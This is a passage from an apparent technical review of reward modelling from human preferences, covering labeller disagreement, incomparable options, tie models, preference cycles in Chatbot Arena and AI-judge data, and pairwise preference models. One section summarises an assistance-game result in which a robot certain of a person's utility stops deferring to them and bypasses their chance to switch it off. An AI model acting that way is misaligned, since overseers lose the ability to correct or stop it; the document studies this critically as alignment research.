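The example gives a reason to doubt the second half of that conclusion. The excess loss is 0.08 bits per comparison with either one feature or two, so the extra feature only moved loss from one term to the other. In general, adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable total loss, because a reward model can always ignore the new features and reproduce its old rewards.

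The theorem that bounds the agreement cost is also limited to rewards whose predictions for each pair are no more lopsided than the averaged votes. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but the best fit to Xing's example violates it. The labellers favour A over C by 60% to 40%, while the fitted reward predicts 73% to 27%.

#### Jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues tested the decomposition on synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot conversations). They turned the Jester ratings into pairwise preferences by comparing them. They computed the features with two pretrained sentence encoders, varied the number of dimensions, and fitted one reward to each group of items with the same features.

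On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased. This part of the result supports the theory and shows that features determine how much of the disagreement in a dataset a reward model has to handle. A low agreement cost might mean that the population agrees, or that the model is too coarse to represent the disagreement.

The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. If each added feature only adds information, the loss of the best possible fit cannot rise as dimensions are added, so any such rise must come from the fitting. The experimenters fitted the rewards by gradient descent with shrinking steps, which may stop short of the optimum when there are many groups. For direct preference optimization, they averaged the rewards implied by a fixed policy within each group, without refitting, so a rise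 in the total is even less surprising. Overfitting, the usual argument for a smaller model, is also unlikely to explain the rise, because they measured the losses on the full datasets and held no data back.

Training the features and the reward together may not produce the best combination. Dong and colleagues studied a repeated process in which each round fits a reward and then shifts the responses towards those with higher reward. They found no guarantee that either source of loss shrinks from round to round, and in a ten-round simulation the total loss increased. They also proved that the process can stop changing only when all the remaining responses have the same reward. That result depends on their update rule, which shifts the latest responses again whenever their rewards differ. Standard RLHF penalises distance from a fixed first-stage model, so training can stop changing the model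 while responses still have different rewards.

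## What a single reward does with missing preferences

A majority cycle shows up in comparison data as a nonzero cycle sum, but a missing preference may not show up. A labeller who can't rank two answers but has to click on one may pick each about half the time, and a Bradley-Terry reward fits those choices perfectly by giving both answers the same score.

At least four situations produce a near-even split. The answers may be equally good. The labellers may be unable to rank them, like the person choosing between law and the clarinet. Half the labellers may firmly prefer one answer and half the other. One answer may also be much worse in a way few people notice, such as a wrong dose halfway through a long medical reply. The fitted reward gap is close to zero in all four, but that is the right number only in the first.

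### How labellers split

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and they disagreed in 39% of them, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The figure for HelpSteer2, with three to five people per pair, was 24%. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and attributed most to taste, not carelessness. Answer length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

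Real reward models can give two answers clearly different rewards even when people disagree about which is better. Developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair, so a three-to-two vote counts the same as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models produced about as large a reward gap on divided pairs as on agreed ones, even when trained on every individual vote. On MultiPref pairs that most labellers called a tie, a model trained on majority labels gave the higher-scoring answer a 66% chance of winning on average, compared with 79% on pairs with broad agreement.

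Asking the same people twice helps show whether a group is divided or its members are undecided. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a small sample, and the second figure doesn't show whether they found those answers nearly equal or hard to compare.

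Without repeated judgements, pairwise votes can't show which groups of labellers exist. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that recovering hidden types of labeller requires rankings of at least three answers. For example, if half the labellers rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all six rankings were equally common. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because B never comes first in the first case.

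### Value, attention and habit

Xing models a labeller's log-odds of choosing one answer over another as

η + β·Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in value the labeller would find after careful thought, β measures how much attention that difference gets, and η is a default habit, such as favouring the answer shown first. Suppose labellers split 60 to 40, which is a log-odds of about 0.41. This split fits Δ = 0.41 with β = 1 and η = 0, but it also fits Δ = 4.1 with β = 0.1 and η = 0. It even fits Δ = −1, where the less popular answer is the better one, if β = 1 and η = 1.41.

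The general proof applies the same arithmetic to every pair. For any rewards and attention levels, the habit term for each pair can be set so that the model matches the observed votes. More votes of the same kind or a bigger reward model therefore can't determine which explanation is right. If we rule out habits, each majority shows which answer is better, but not by how much. An exactly even split fits any reward gap in either direction, because attention may be zero.

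The cycle-sum test also fails to detect some labelling habits. If labellers favour a familiar format, each answer in that format gets the same bonus in all its comparisons. The cycle sums can then stay at zero even though the fitted reward reflects formatting as well as value.

When attention (β) is low, a near-even vote can carry little information about which answer is better, although statisticians often regard such votes as the most informative because their outcomes are the hardest to predict. Suppose one answer is better by one point, each answer is equally likely to be the better one, and there is no habit. The label then favours the better answer with probability σ(β), which is close to one half when β is low. Yet before anyone knows which answer is better, the label has one full bit of randomness whatever the value of β.

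- With β = 2, the label is right 88% of the time and carries 0.47 bits of information about which answer is better.
- With β = 0.2, it is right 55% of the time and carries about 0.007 bits.
- With β = 0, it is a fair coin and carries none.

When attention β is small, the information shrinks with its square. Xing also derives a minimum number of labels needed to find the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error. With a one-point gap, that minimum is 4 when β is 1 and 325 when β is 0.1.

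This model still assumes that careful thought would yield a number for Δ. No such number exists when a person can't rank the answers even after careful thought.

### How forced choice makes a rational person look irrational

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that forced choices can lead an AI system to avoid human supervision. They study an assistance game in which a robot aims only to maximise a person's utility, which it must learn from the person's choices. The robot can carry out a new plan, keep the status quo, or defer to the person, who can then approve the plan or switch the robot off. If the person always picks what is better for them, the robot does at least as well by deferring as by deciding alone. But if the person sometimes errs, a robot that is certain of their utility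 does better by deciding alone.

The person in their model is rational but has two utilities. When forced to choose, they put a weight w on the first utility and 1 − w on the second, and the weight varies a little from one occasion to the next. Write Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the advantage of x over y on each utility, t for the average weight and τ for its standard deviation. The probability of choosing x is then approximately

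Φ( [t·Δ₁ + (1 − t)·Δ₂] / (τ·|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To an observer who assumes a single utility, this looks like a person making random errors, and the errors are largest where the two utilities conflict.

In the career example, suppose the weight has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The person picks law (A) over music (B) half the time. They pick the better-paid legal career (A⁺) over music 62% of the time, and over the ordinary legal career every time, because both utilities are higher with the raise. No single reward fits these frequencies, because A and B would need equal rewards, while A⁺ would need a reward far above A's but only about 0.5 above B's.

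A robot that is certain of the averaged utility treats the person's wavering as error and never defers. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual way of aligning AI is "flawed from the start", and that people must be able to report that two options are incomparable. They prove that if people can do this and each utility has a separate payoff, no other action dominates deferring to a rational person.

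The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It permits deferral but doesn't require it, because neither deferring nor acting dominates when the plan and the status quo are incomparable. If the person also makes real mistakes and the robot is certain of their utilities, acting without deferring dominates again. Much of the protection comes from the robot's uncertainty, which can lead it to defer even with forced-choice data. Forced choices also reveal the person's usual weighting, but they don't show that the person would have accepted others.

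### Why a tie option is not enough

The obvious repair is to let labellers declare a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses two statistical models that allow this. In Rao and Kupper's model from 1967, a judge can't perceive differences below a threshold α. If d is the first answer's reward minus the second's, the first answer wins with probability σ(d − α), the second wins with probability σ(−d − α), and the rest are ties. With α set so that equal answers tie half the time, ties fall to 25% at a gap of two points and 5% at four. Davidson's model from 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, so ties also peak at a gap of zero.

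Training on a tie pulls the rewards of the two answers together. Chen and colleagues found that adding tied pairs to ordinary direct preference optimization made translations and summaries worse, while versions built on models that allow ties did not. Their ties were pairs with nearly equal automatic scores, so the experiment did not test incomparable answers.

People also seem to use the tie button mainly when two answers are close in quality. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, where 30–40% of comparisons end in a draw. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but they hardly depended on how close the two chatbots' overall ratings were. The paper treats this as evidence that a draw doesn't mean the two chatbots are equally good. The two answers could still be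 equally good, since any competent chatbot gets an easy factual question right. Draws were less common on the most subjective questions, where we might expect more incomparable answers.

Suppose that in a small-improvement test, labellers call A and B a tie, prefer A⁺, a slightly improved version of A, to A nearly every time, and still call A⁺ and B a tie. A tie model does not capture this pattern, because the two ties put all three rewards close together, while the clear preference for A⁺ over A requires a large gap between their rewards.

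Developers could run this test by correcting one wrong figure in an answer, which leaves its length and style alone. They would need other checks as well, because an even split with A⁺ has several possible causes. In pure cases, the results would look like this:

| Cause of the even split between A and B | Same person, asked again | A⁺ against B | With more time or expert help |
|---|---|---|---|
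| Equal value | Switches or calls a tie | A⁺ wins | Still even |
| No ranking | Switches or declines to choose | Near even | Usually still even |
| People disagree | Gives the same answer | Near even | Still even |
| Unnoticed difference | Switches | Near even if the correction also goes unnoticed | The better answer wins |

A labeller may spot the corrected figure when the two texts are otherwise identical but miss it when the texts differ completely. Highlighting the correction in both comparisons would reduce this problem.

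### Learning a vector of rewards

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the judge give four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. They then fit several rewards at once, which amounts to learning a multi-utility representation from noisy data. If δ lists the first option's advantage on each of d objectives, the four answers get these scores:

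- first better: half the sum of δ
- second better: minus half the sum of δ
- equally good: a constant α
- incomparable: γ·√d·(standard deviation of δ) + β

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The constant γ sets how sensitive the judge is to conflict, and β (unrelated to attention here) sets the judge's general tendency to answer "incomparable". With one objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model becomes Davidson's tie model.

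The table multiplies the career scores by five and uses α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

| Comparison | Advantages | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against an identical career | (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| A against B | (4, −4) | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| A⁺ against B | (4.25, −3.75) | 6% | 4% | 13% | 78% |
| A career better by 4 on both scales | (4, 4) | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |

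The raise barely affects the comparison with music, as the small-improvement test requires.

The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The developer must know the number of objectives, each reward must be a linear function of known features, and the judge must answer "incomparable" because objectives conflict, not because the question is confusing. Drago and colleagues cite older experiments in which people put off decisions both when options conflicted and when they were similarly attractive, so a plain "skip" button would not distinguish between these cases.

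Fitting multiple objectives is also harder than fitting a single reward. The model must make "incomparable" the most likely answer when each option is better on at least one objective, but not when the options are equal. The paper proves that no model with this pattern has a convex loss, so training may stop at a solution that isn't the best. For two objectives, it gives a method that finds the best fit.

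Even unlimited data determine the reward vector only partly, though they do determine the sum of the rewards. With two objectives, they also determine the individual rewards, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the same answers. A policy trained on the learned rewards with nearly equal weights is still Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. With two objectives, this also holds for other weights, but with three, the guarantee is only approximate when the weights are very unequal.

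In the multi-utility theorem, multiplying one utility by ten changes no preference, so it is surprising that the sum can be recovered. The model fixes the utilities' relative scales by assuming that clear preferences become more likely as the unweighted sum grows. The extra information comes from an assumption about noise, as it does for Bradley-Terry reward gaps.

The only experiment is an illustration in a grid world, a simple simulated environment, with two and three objectives. In another small demonstration, Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person who could keep both options when each was better on one utility. From 100 such choices, a statistical model recovered the shape of both utilities, up to a stretching of each scale. Neither study tested how labellers would use an "incomparable" button on long texts. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that they could use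 it reliably, because telling incomparability from indifference or uncertainty takes careful conceptual work. Wang adds that relying on a few trained experts would make the data less representative.

### Keeping the rewards apart

A vector of rewards can represent incomplete preferences, but adding the rewards into a single score removes the incompleteness. If a developer scores answers by, say, 50% helpfulness and 50% harmlessness, every pair of answers is either ranked or exactly tied, and any small improvement to either answer breaks the tie. Wang makes this point about the planning software in self-driving cars, which combines safety, comfort and progress into one cost using weights that engineers tune in test scenarios. Training a language model on a weighted sum of rewards likewise settles the trade-offs before anyone uses the model.

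Keeping every objective separate can leave too many options unranked. If each objective has a veto, preventing an atrocity and eating a piece of cake are unranked, because the cake tastes better. Wang suggests an ensemble of reward models, each using one acceptable weighting of the objectives. The ensemble ranks one option above another only if every model does. If acceptable weights on security run from 40% to 60%, the ensemble still doesn't rank A against B, or A⁺ against B. But A and B each score at least 0.52 under every acceptable weighting, and the orchestra's office job (D) always scores 0.5, so the ensemble ranks both careers above it. With separate vetoes, D was unranked against both. Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and has not tested it. Someone also has to decide which weightings are acceptable.

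### Acting when the rewards disagree

The main objection to leaving preferences incomplete is that a system often has to act anyway. Wang accepts that a car that handed control to its driver at every hard trade-off would be useless and dangerous. When little is at stake, as in a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, picking arbitrarily is fine. Incomplete rewards still help by ruling out options that every model rejects.

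*Unanimity with a default* keeps the current option unless every model ranks another option higher. Starting from D, the ensemble moves to law or music and then stays there. This is the veto rule that stops the money pump against incomplete preferences. But the result depends on the starting point, and an ensemble with a wide range of weightings would stay stuck at D. Some situations also have no neutral default. For example, braking is also risky for a car in traffic.

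*The worst-case rule* ranks each career by its lowest score in the ensemble, so it always produces a complete ranking. Here A⁺ comes first with 0.57, A and B tie at 0.52, and D comes last, so the raise now determines the choice between law and music. Each option's rank depends only on the model that scores it lowest, and the rule has the same problem of scale as other worst-case rules.

*Asking the person* is the only one of the three that can add new information. If the person has a preference that the system hasn't learned, the answer supplies it. If they have none, they may pick at random, though Wang and Chang both hold that people can often form a preference by deliberating. Questions take time, and Benavoli and colleagues show that if communication carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of the person's utilities never defers, even when the person is perfectly rational.

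People can also settle trade-offs in advance. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded deaths, regional inequality and transport distance under each. They ruled out every policy that another matched or beat on all three measures, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Each policy ranks all candidates automatically, for example by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance, so nobody has to settle the trade-off again when an organ becomes available.

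## Cycles measured in human and AI preference data

The more cyclic real comparisons are, the more a single reward loses in practice. Xing found that votes from Chatbot Arena are slightly cyclic, though more so than chance would produce. The site pools votes from many people on many prompts, so this doesn't show that any individual has cyclic preferences. AI judges are easier to study, because a researcher can ask one judge about every pair.

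### Circulation in Chatbot Arena votes

The dataset contains 57,477 comparisons between 64 chatbots, all from 2024 or earlier. Xing dropped the ties (31% of the total), kept pairs of chatbots with at least 100 remaining votes, and then kept the largest set of chatbots that those pairs link together. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 chatbots.

The projection behind Bradley-Terry fitting splits the log-odds for these pairs into score differences and a cyclic part. Xing squared both parts, weighted each pair by its number of votes, and found that the cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total.

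Some of that is noise. Even if one score per chatbot explained every true win rate, a few hundred votes per pair would give slightly wrong estimates, and the errors would not cancel around loops. Xing used a bootstrap test to find out how much circulation noise alone would produce:

1. Fit a Bradley-Terry score to each chatbot.
2. Treat the fitted win rates as the true ones, and simulate as many votes for each pair as the real data contain.
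3. Compute the cyclic share of the simulated votes.
4. Repeat the simulation 2,000 times.

The simulated share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one run in 20. Fewer than 1% of runs reached 4.2% (p = 0.008), so noise is unlikely to explain all of the circulation.

Ignoring the cycles worsens the fit very little. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote compared with a model that matches every observed win rate, and much of that loss is noise. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures the total misfit, was 70.6, while noise alone would give about 43, one for each independent loop in the data. Spread over 15,001 votes, the excess is about 0.0013 bits per vote, roughly a sixtieth of the loss for Condorcet's three voters.

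The finding also depends somewhat on how ties are counted and which pairs are included. It holds with a minimum of 50 or 200 votes per pair (p = 0.046 and 0.008). If ties count as half a win for each side, p rises to 0.06, and the effect is no longer significant when sparsely compared pairs are also included. Coding prompts had the largest excess, with a share of 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, but there were too few votes to rule out chance (p = 0.088). Mathematical prompts had no excess.

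#### Pooling and the choice of pairs

The cyclic share can be nonzero even when the pooled votes contain no cycle. Xing also analysed an older experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive participant responded six times as strongly to a given difference as the least sensitive. If these two people compared A, B and C, where A is one step better than B and B is one step better than C, and their votes were pooled equally, A would beat B 77% of the time, B would beat C 77% of the time, and A would beat C 85% of the time. A Bradley-Terry score that fitted the first two rates would predict 92% for the third. The cycle sum is 0.70, about a third of the sum for Condorcet's voters, even though both people rank the options identically.

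Pooling prompts has the same effect if chatbots are nearly tied on easy prompts and far apart on hard ones. It can even create a majority cycle if different chatbots are best at code, poetry and advice. But reward models score answers to each prompt separately, so one could fit the votes on every prompt exactly even if the pooled votes circulate.

The other caveat is that Chatbot Arena chose which chatbots to compare. The analysis covers 74 of the 496 possible pairs among 32 chatbots, and the remaining pairs might show more or less circulation.

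#### An overall winner despite a cycle

Real votes can also contain a cycle among models that lose to an overall winner. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports one in Arena votes on tasks with images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp, an experimental model from 2025, beat every other chatbot in the set. Every dataset the paper checked had an overall winner of this kind, although violations of transitivity were common.

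They count any win rate above 50% as a win, so some of these cycles could be chance results between closely matched chatbots. Their method can still find the overall winner without a full ranking, by showing that each of the other chatbots loses to at least one rival. A Bradley-Terry fit is less reliable for this because it can rank an overall winner second, as in Xing's example.

### Newer tests for cycles

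The classical test, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published in 1940, counts the triples of items whose majorities form a cycle, but ignores how large the majorities are. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops tests for comparisons that record a margin, such as the points difference in a game. The basic test fits one score per item, squares the gap between each pair's average margin and its score difference, and adds up the squares, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. A total larger than noise would produce is evidence that one score per item doesn't fit the data.

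Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and a cyclic component built from two triples. Their test detected the cyclic component 82% of the time, while the classical test detected it 8% of the time, barely above the usual 5% false-alarm rate. They also tested nine seasons of American professional basketball, and in every season the test rejected the model that gives each team a single score. However, most pairs of seasons shared fewer than half of their "cyclical" teams, so much of the pattern did not persist.

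The theory also shows when a test cannot detect cycles. If the compared pairs contain no loop, a set of scores fits the average margins perfectly, whatever people's preferences are. Many datasets for reward models contain only two answers per prompt, so no test could find a cycle among those answers. With many items, a few cyclic triples can also escape detection unless the researcher knows where to look.

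#### Estimating the cyclic part

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) estimates the cyclic part together with the scores. In its model, the log-odds for each pair are the sum of a score difference, a cyclic term and the effects of known features of the pairing. A Bayesian prior pulls most of the cyclic terms towards zero but lets a few be large.

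The model gives a probability that the options can be ranked at all, whereas a conventional test gives only a yes-or-no result. If a full ranking isn't credible, researchers can still use the model to sort the options into ordered blocks. But the number of cyclic terms grows quickly with the number of options. Thirty-two chatbots have 31 independent score differences and 465 independent cyclic terms, so with votes on only 74 pairs, the result would depend heavily on the prior. Okahara and colleagues applied the model to records of dominance among animals, but nobody has yet reported results from applying it to labellers' judgements.

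#### Testing for transitivity itself

Most tests assume transitivity and check whether the data contradict it. If the data don't, the preferences may be transitive or the data may be too sparse to tell. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead starts from the null hypothesis that weak stochastic transitivity, the condition on choice probabilities that Tversky tested, does not hold. Rejecting that hypothesis is positive evidence that the options have a consistent ranking.

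For every three options, the test measures how far the votes are from the nearest pattern that violates transitivity, and it uses the smallest of these distances. Suppose each pair gets 100 independent votes, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by 60 to 40. The nearest violation is a tie between A and C, because transitivity requires A to beat C if A beats B and B beats C. The test statistic is 4.03, just below the 4.23 needed at the 5% level, so Toyoda's test cannot rule out a violation, even though a conventional test finds no sign of a cycle. With 110 votes per pair and the same percentages, the statistic is 4.43 and the votes support a ranking.

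Adding options does not increase the chance of wrongly declaring the data transitive, because every triple has to pass. It does make passing harder, since one closely matched triple can prevent that conclusion. The test also requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, so it can't be used on the Arena votes. Passing would not justify a Bradley-Terry reward, which also requires zero cycle sums.

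### What human data leave out

To show that an individual has cyclic preferences between long answers, researchers would need one person to judge all three pairs among three answers to the same prompt, preferably more than once. None of these studies tests people this way.

A large dataset isn't enough by itself to measure cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. Most of its source material comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, through a dataset that infers preferences from readers' votes. That dataset treats one comment as preferred to another if it has a higher score despite being posted later. Preferences inferred this way can never form a cycle, even if the readers' own preferences do.

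### AI judges

Developers use AI judges to label training data and to rank chatbots. When people are tested on long texts, one of the main obstacles is that they remember their earlier verdicts. An AI judge that starts each comparison afresh avoids this problem.

Jahan and colleagues had three language models judge pairs of long answers to a question, taking the majority of each model's three verdicts on a pair. They tested transitivity only on triples where the first two verdicts formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so a judge choosing at random would complete a cycle half the time. GPT-4o (2024) violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4-Scout (2025) in 12.2%, and Gemini-2.5-flash (2025) in 15.3%. The paper's discussion doesn't give the number of triples, so the difference between Llama-4-Scout and Gemini-2.5-flash may be due to chance.

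All three judges agreed with the human preferences 68–69% of the time, so the more consistent judges were not noticeably more accurate. A simple statistical model that added up differences in nine quality scores, such as completeness and coherence, also reached 68%. It amounts to a Bradley-Terry reward with nine features, so it cannot produce a cycle. But about 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the inferred preferences can't contain cycles either, so this result is little evidence of how much accuracy a transitive reward would lose on human judgements that contain cycles.

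#### Answer order and similar quality

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for causes of non-transitivity. They had two older models judge different chatbots' answers to the same instructions, showing each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results. GPT-4-Turbo, from November 2023, violated transitivity on about 4% of instructions when the three chatbots differed widely in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 2023, had rates of 21–23% in every case, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses.

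| Judge | Released | Study | Violations | Coin-toss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2023 | Xu and colleagues | 21–23% | 25% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 2023 | Xu and colleagues | 4–8% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% | 50% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2025 | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% | 50% |

Stronger models have since replaced all five, and these rates may not apply to current judges.

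A bias toward whichever answer comes first can alone create a cycle. If a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, and picks the first answer each time, its verdicts form a cycle even if the three answers are identical. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 96% of instructions had at least one verdict that changed with the order of the answers. Jahan and colleagues found smaller order effects. Swapping the answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-4-Scout by about two percentage points and barely changed GPT-4o's. Average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when individual verdicts reverse, though, because some become right as others become wrong.

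For GPT-4-Turbo, showing the judge each pair in both orders produced 17–44% fewer violations than choosing an order at random. Some violations remained even when all three verdicts were the same in both orders, so position bias explains only part of the problem. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased violations. Allowing ties increased both, whereas people in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment were more consistent when they could leave gambles unranked.

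Xu and colleagues found that averaging over many instructions removed the outright cycles. There was no majority cycle among 20 chatbots when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders, but small inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, yet they beat Claude 3 Opus's 72% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o's. The cycle sum is only 0.19 in size. Such differences still matter when a leaderboard compares every chatbot with one fixed opponent, because only a fifth of the chatbots kept the same rank whichever opponent was used. Comparing all pairs and fitting Bradley-Terry scores brought the ranking slightly closer to the human one on Chatbot Arena, raising the rank correlation from 0.950 to 0.964 after an adjustment for answer length. Fitting one score per chatbot to all the comparisons works well when circulation is this mild.

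### Several orderings behind one model's choices

An AI model's apparent cycles may come from switching between consistent rankings, as Regenwetter and colleagues proposed for people choosing gambles. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), using seven openly available models released between 2024 and 2026. The models compared 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings.

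The first test was whether a single ranking with random noise could explain the choices. This explanation requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as in either of those comparisons. Nearly every AI model violated this condition by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order were held fixed. The condition is much stricter than the absence of cycles, and even Birnbaum's example of one fixed ranking with unequal error rates violates it.

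Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. For each comparison, the mixture draws one ordering k at random. The probability of choosing i over j is then

αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)·σ(θₖᵢ − θₖⱼ),

where θₖᵢ is item i's score in that ordering and αₖ is the chance of a random pick. To check for overfitting, they withheld all comparisons of some pairs and predicted them from the rest. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. In about a third of the 28 combinations of model and task, though, one ordering was enough.

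The number of fitted orderings is weak evidence of how many a model really has. On jokes and city sizes, the mixture improved predictions little or not at all, yet it used the equivalent of almost five orderings for one model's city-size judgements. Chawla and colleagues compared a single ordering with a mixture of several, but didn't test a model that allows true cycles. Their results show that many of the inconsistencies can be explained without cyclic preferences, but don't rule out such preferences.

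The orderings also mean different things in different tasks. In human answers to the moral dilemmas, the most common ordering (59%) spared children and pregnant women, and another (26%) spared doctors and executives. These orderings seem to reflect different values. On city sizes, DeepSeek-R1 14B, from 2025, placed Denver third in two orderings and 41st in its most common one. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States, so these orderings reflect confusion about a fact.

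### Removing cycles before training

If cycles in training data are errors, a developer might delete them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, did this with verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max, a 2025 model used as a judge. For each question, they drew a graph of which answers beat which, treating a verdict that changed with the order of the answers as a tie. They then found groups in which a chain of wins or ties led from every answer to every other. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that contradicted this ranking, which left about 80% of the data.

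A smaller judge trained on the cleaned data put 50.5% of answers in such groups, compared with 64.3% for one trained on all the data, but its agreement with people was only 0.6 percentage points higher. The group percentages are much higher than the violation rates for other judges because they are shares of answers rather than of triples. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently except that the last beats the first, all seven belong to one group, although only five of the 35 triples are cycles.

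Yu and colleagues' method also removes patterns that aren't cycles of strict preference. Suppose A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. This is the coffee drinker's pattern, in which a person notices large differences but not small ones. The method treats the three answers as a cyclic group, ranks A and B as tied above C, and discards the tie between B and C.

Filtering can remove cyclic judgements even if it isn't designed to detect cycles. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and trained Bradley-Terry reward models on 26 million of them. In the large-scale stage, they kept a pair without further checks if an earlier reward model confidently agreed with its label, and used AI judges and a second reward model to help decide what to do with the rest. A reward model must disagree with at least one judgement in any cycle, so that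 judgement gets further checks whether or not it was a mistake. The resulting models outperformed other open reward models on seven benchmarks. This suggests that the curation as a whole helped, but does not show that the discarded judgements were wrong.

Filtering is best justified when a question has a factual answer, because at least one verdict in a cycle must then be wrong. But counting wins may not identify the wrong verdict, and removing contradictions from DeepSeek-R1's verdicts on Denver could leave a consistent but wrong ranking. Filtering is also reasonable when a verdict changes after the answers are reordered or the judge is asked again. A cycle that the same judge consistently repeats in both orders is harder to dismiss as noise.

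When a cycle comes from pooling people who disagree, there may be no error to remove. With the votes of Condorcet's three voters, each option has one majority win, so Yu and colleagues' method would treat all three as tied and discard every majority verdict. Deleting only one verdict would produce a ranking, but the winner would depend on which verdict was deleted. Liu, Zeng and colleagues give annotators a guideline for each pair on which qualities to look for. This may resolve some disagreements by settling whose criterion counts and having everyone apply it.

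Filtering out cycles does not fix every problem with using a single reward. In Xing's example, the fitted reward ranks B above A even though the majority prefers A. The example contains no majority cycle, so a cycle filter would remove nothing.

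## Training experiments with models that can represent cycles

A model that scores two responses against each other can represent a cycle, which no single reward can do. Researchers have built such models, tested how well they predict preferences, and used them to train language models. This training needs a different objective because a cycle has no highest-scoring response.

### Scoring pairs with vectors

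The simplest design is a language model trained to predict, from the prompt and two responses, which response people choose. It can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing every pair among K responses takes on the order of K² runs, and its prediction may depend on which response comes first. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed the general preference model, which requires less computation. It processes each response once to produce a vector (a list of numbers), and a fixed formula turns any two vectors into the log-odds that one response beats the other.

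In the smallest version, each response has two numbers, a and b. The log-odds that response 1 beats response 2 are

s(1, 2) = a₁·b₂ − b₁·a₂.

Swapping the two responses changes only the sign, so their order does not affect which one the model prefers. If b equals 1 for every response, the formula becomes a₁ − a₂, which is the Bradley-Terry model with a as the reward.

Cycles appear when the vectors point in directions spread around a circle. For vectors of length one, the score is the sine of the angle from the first response to the second. If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the angle from each response to the next is 120°, whose sine is about 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all equally strongly. Multiplying the scores by 0.8 gives log-odds of about log 2, which corresponds to the two-to-one majorities of Condorcet's three voters. The model computes such a multiplier from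 the prompt.

Larger versions use several pairs of numbers and add up their scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough pairs of numbers, the formula can reproduce any table of log-odds among a finite set of responses. It still gives every pair of responses a score, so, like SSB utility, it can represent a missing preference only as a tie.

### Adding a separate reward

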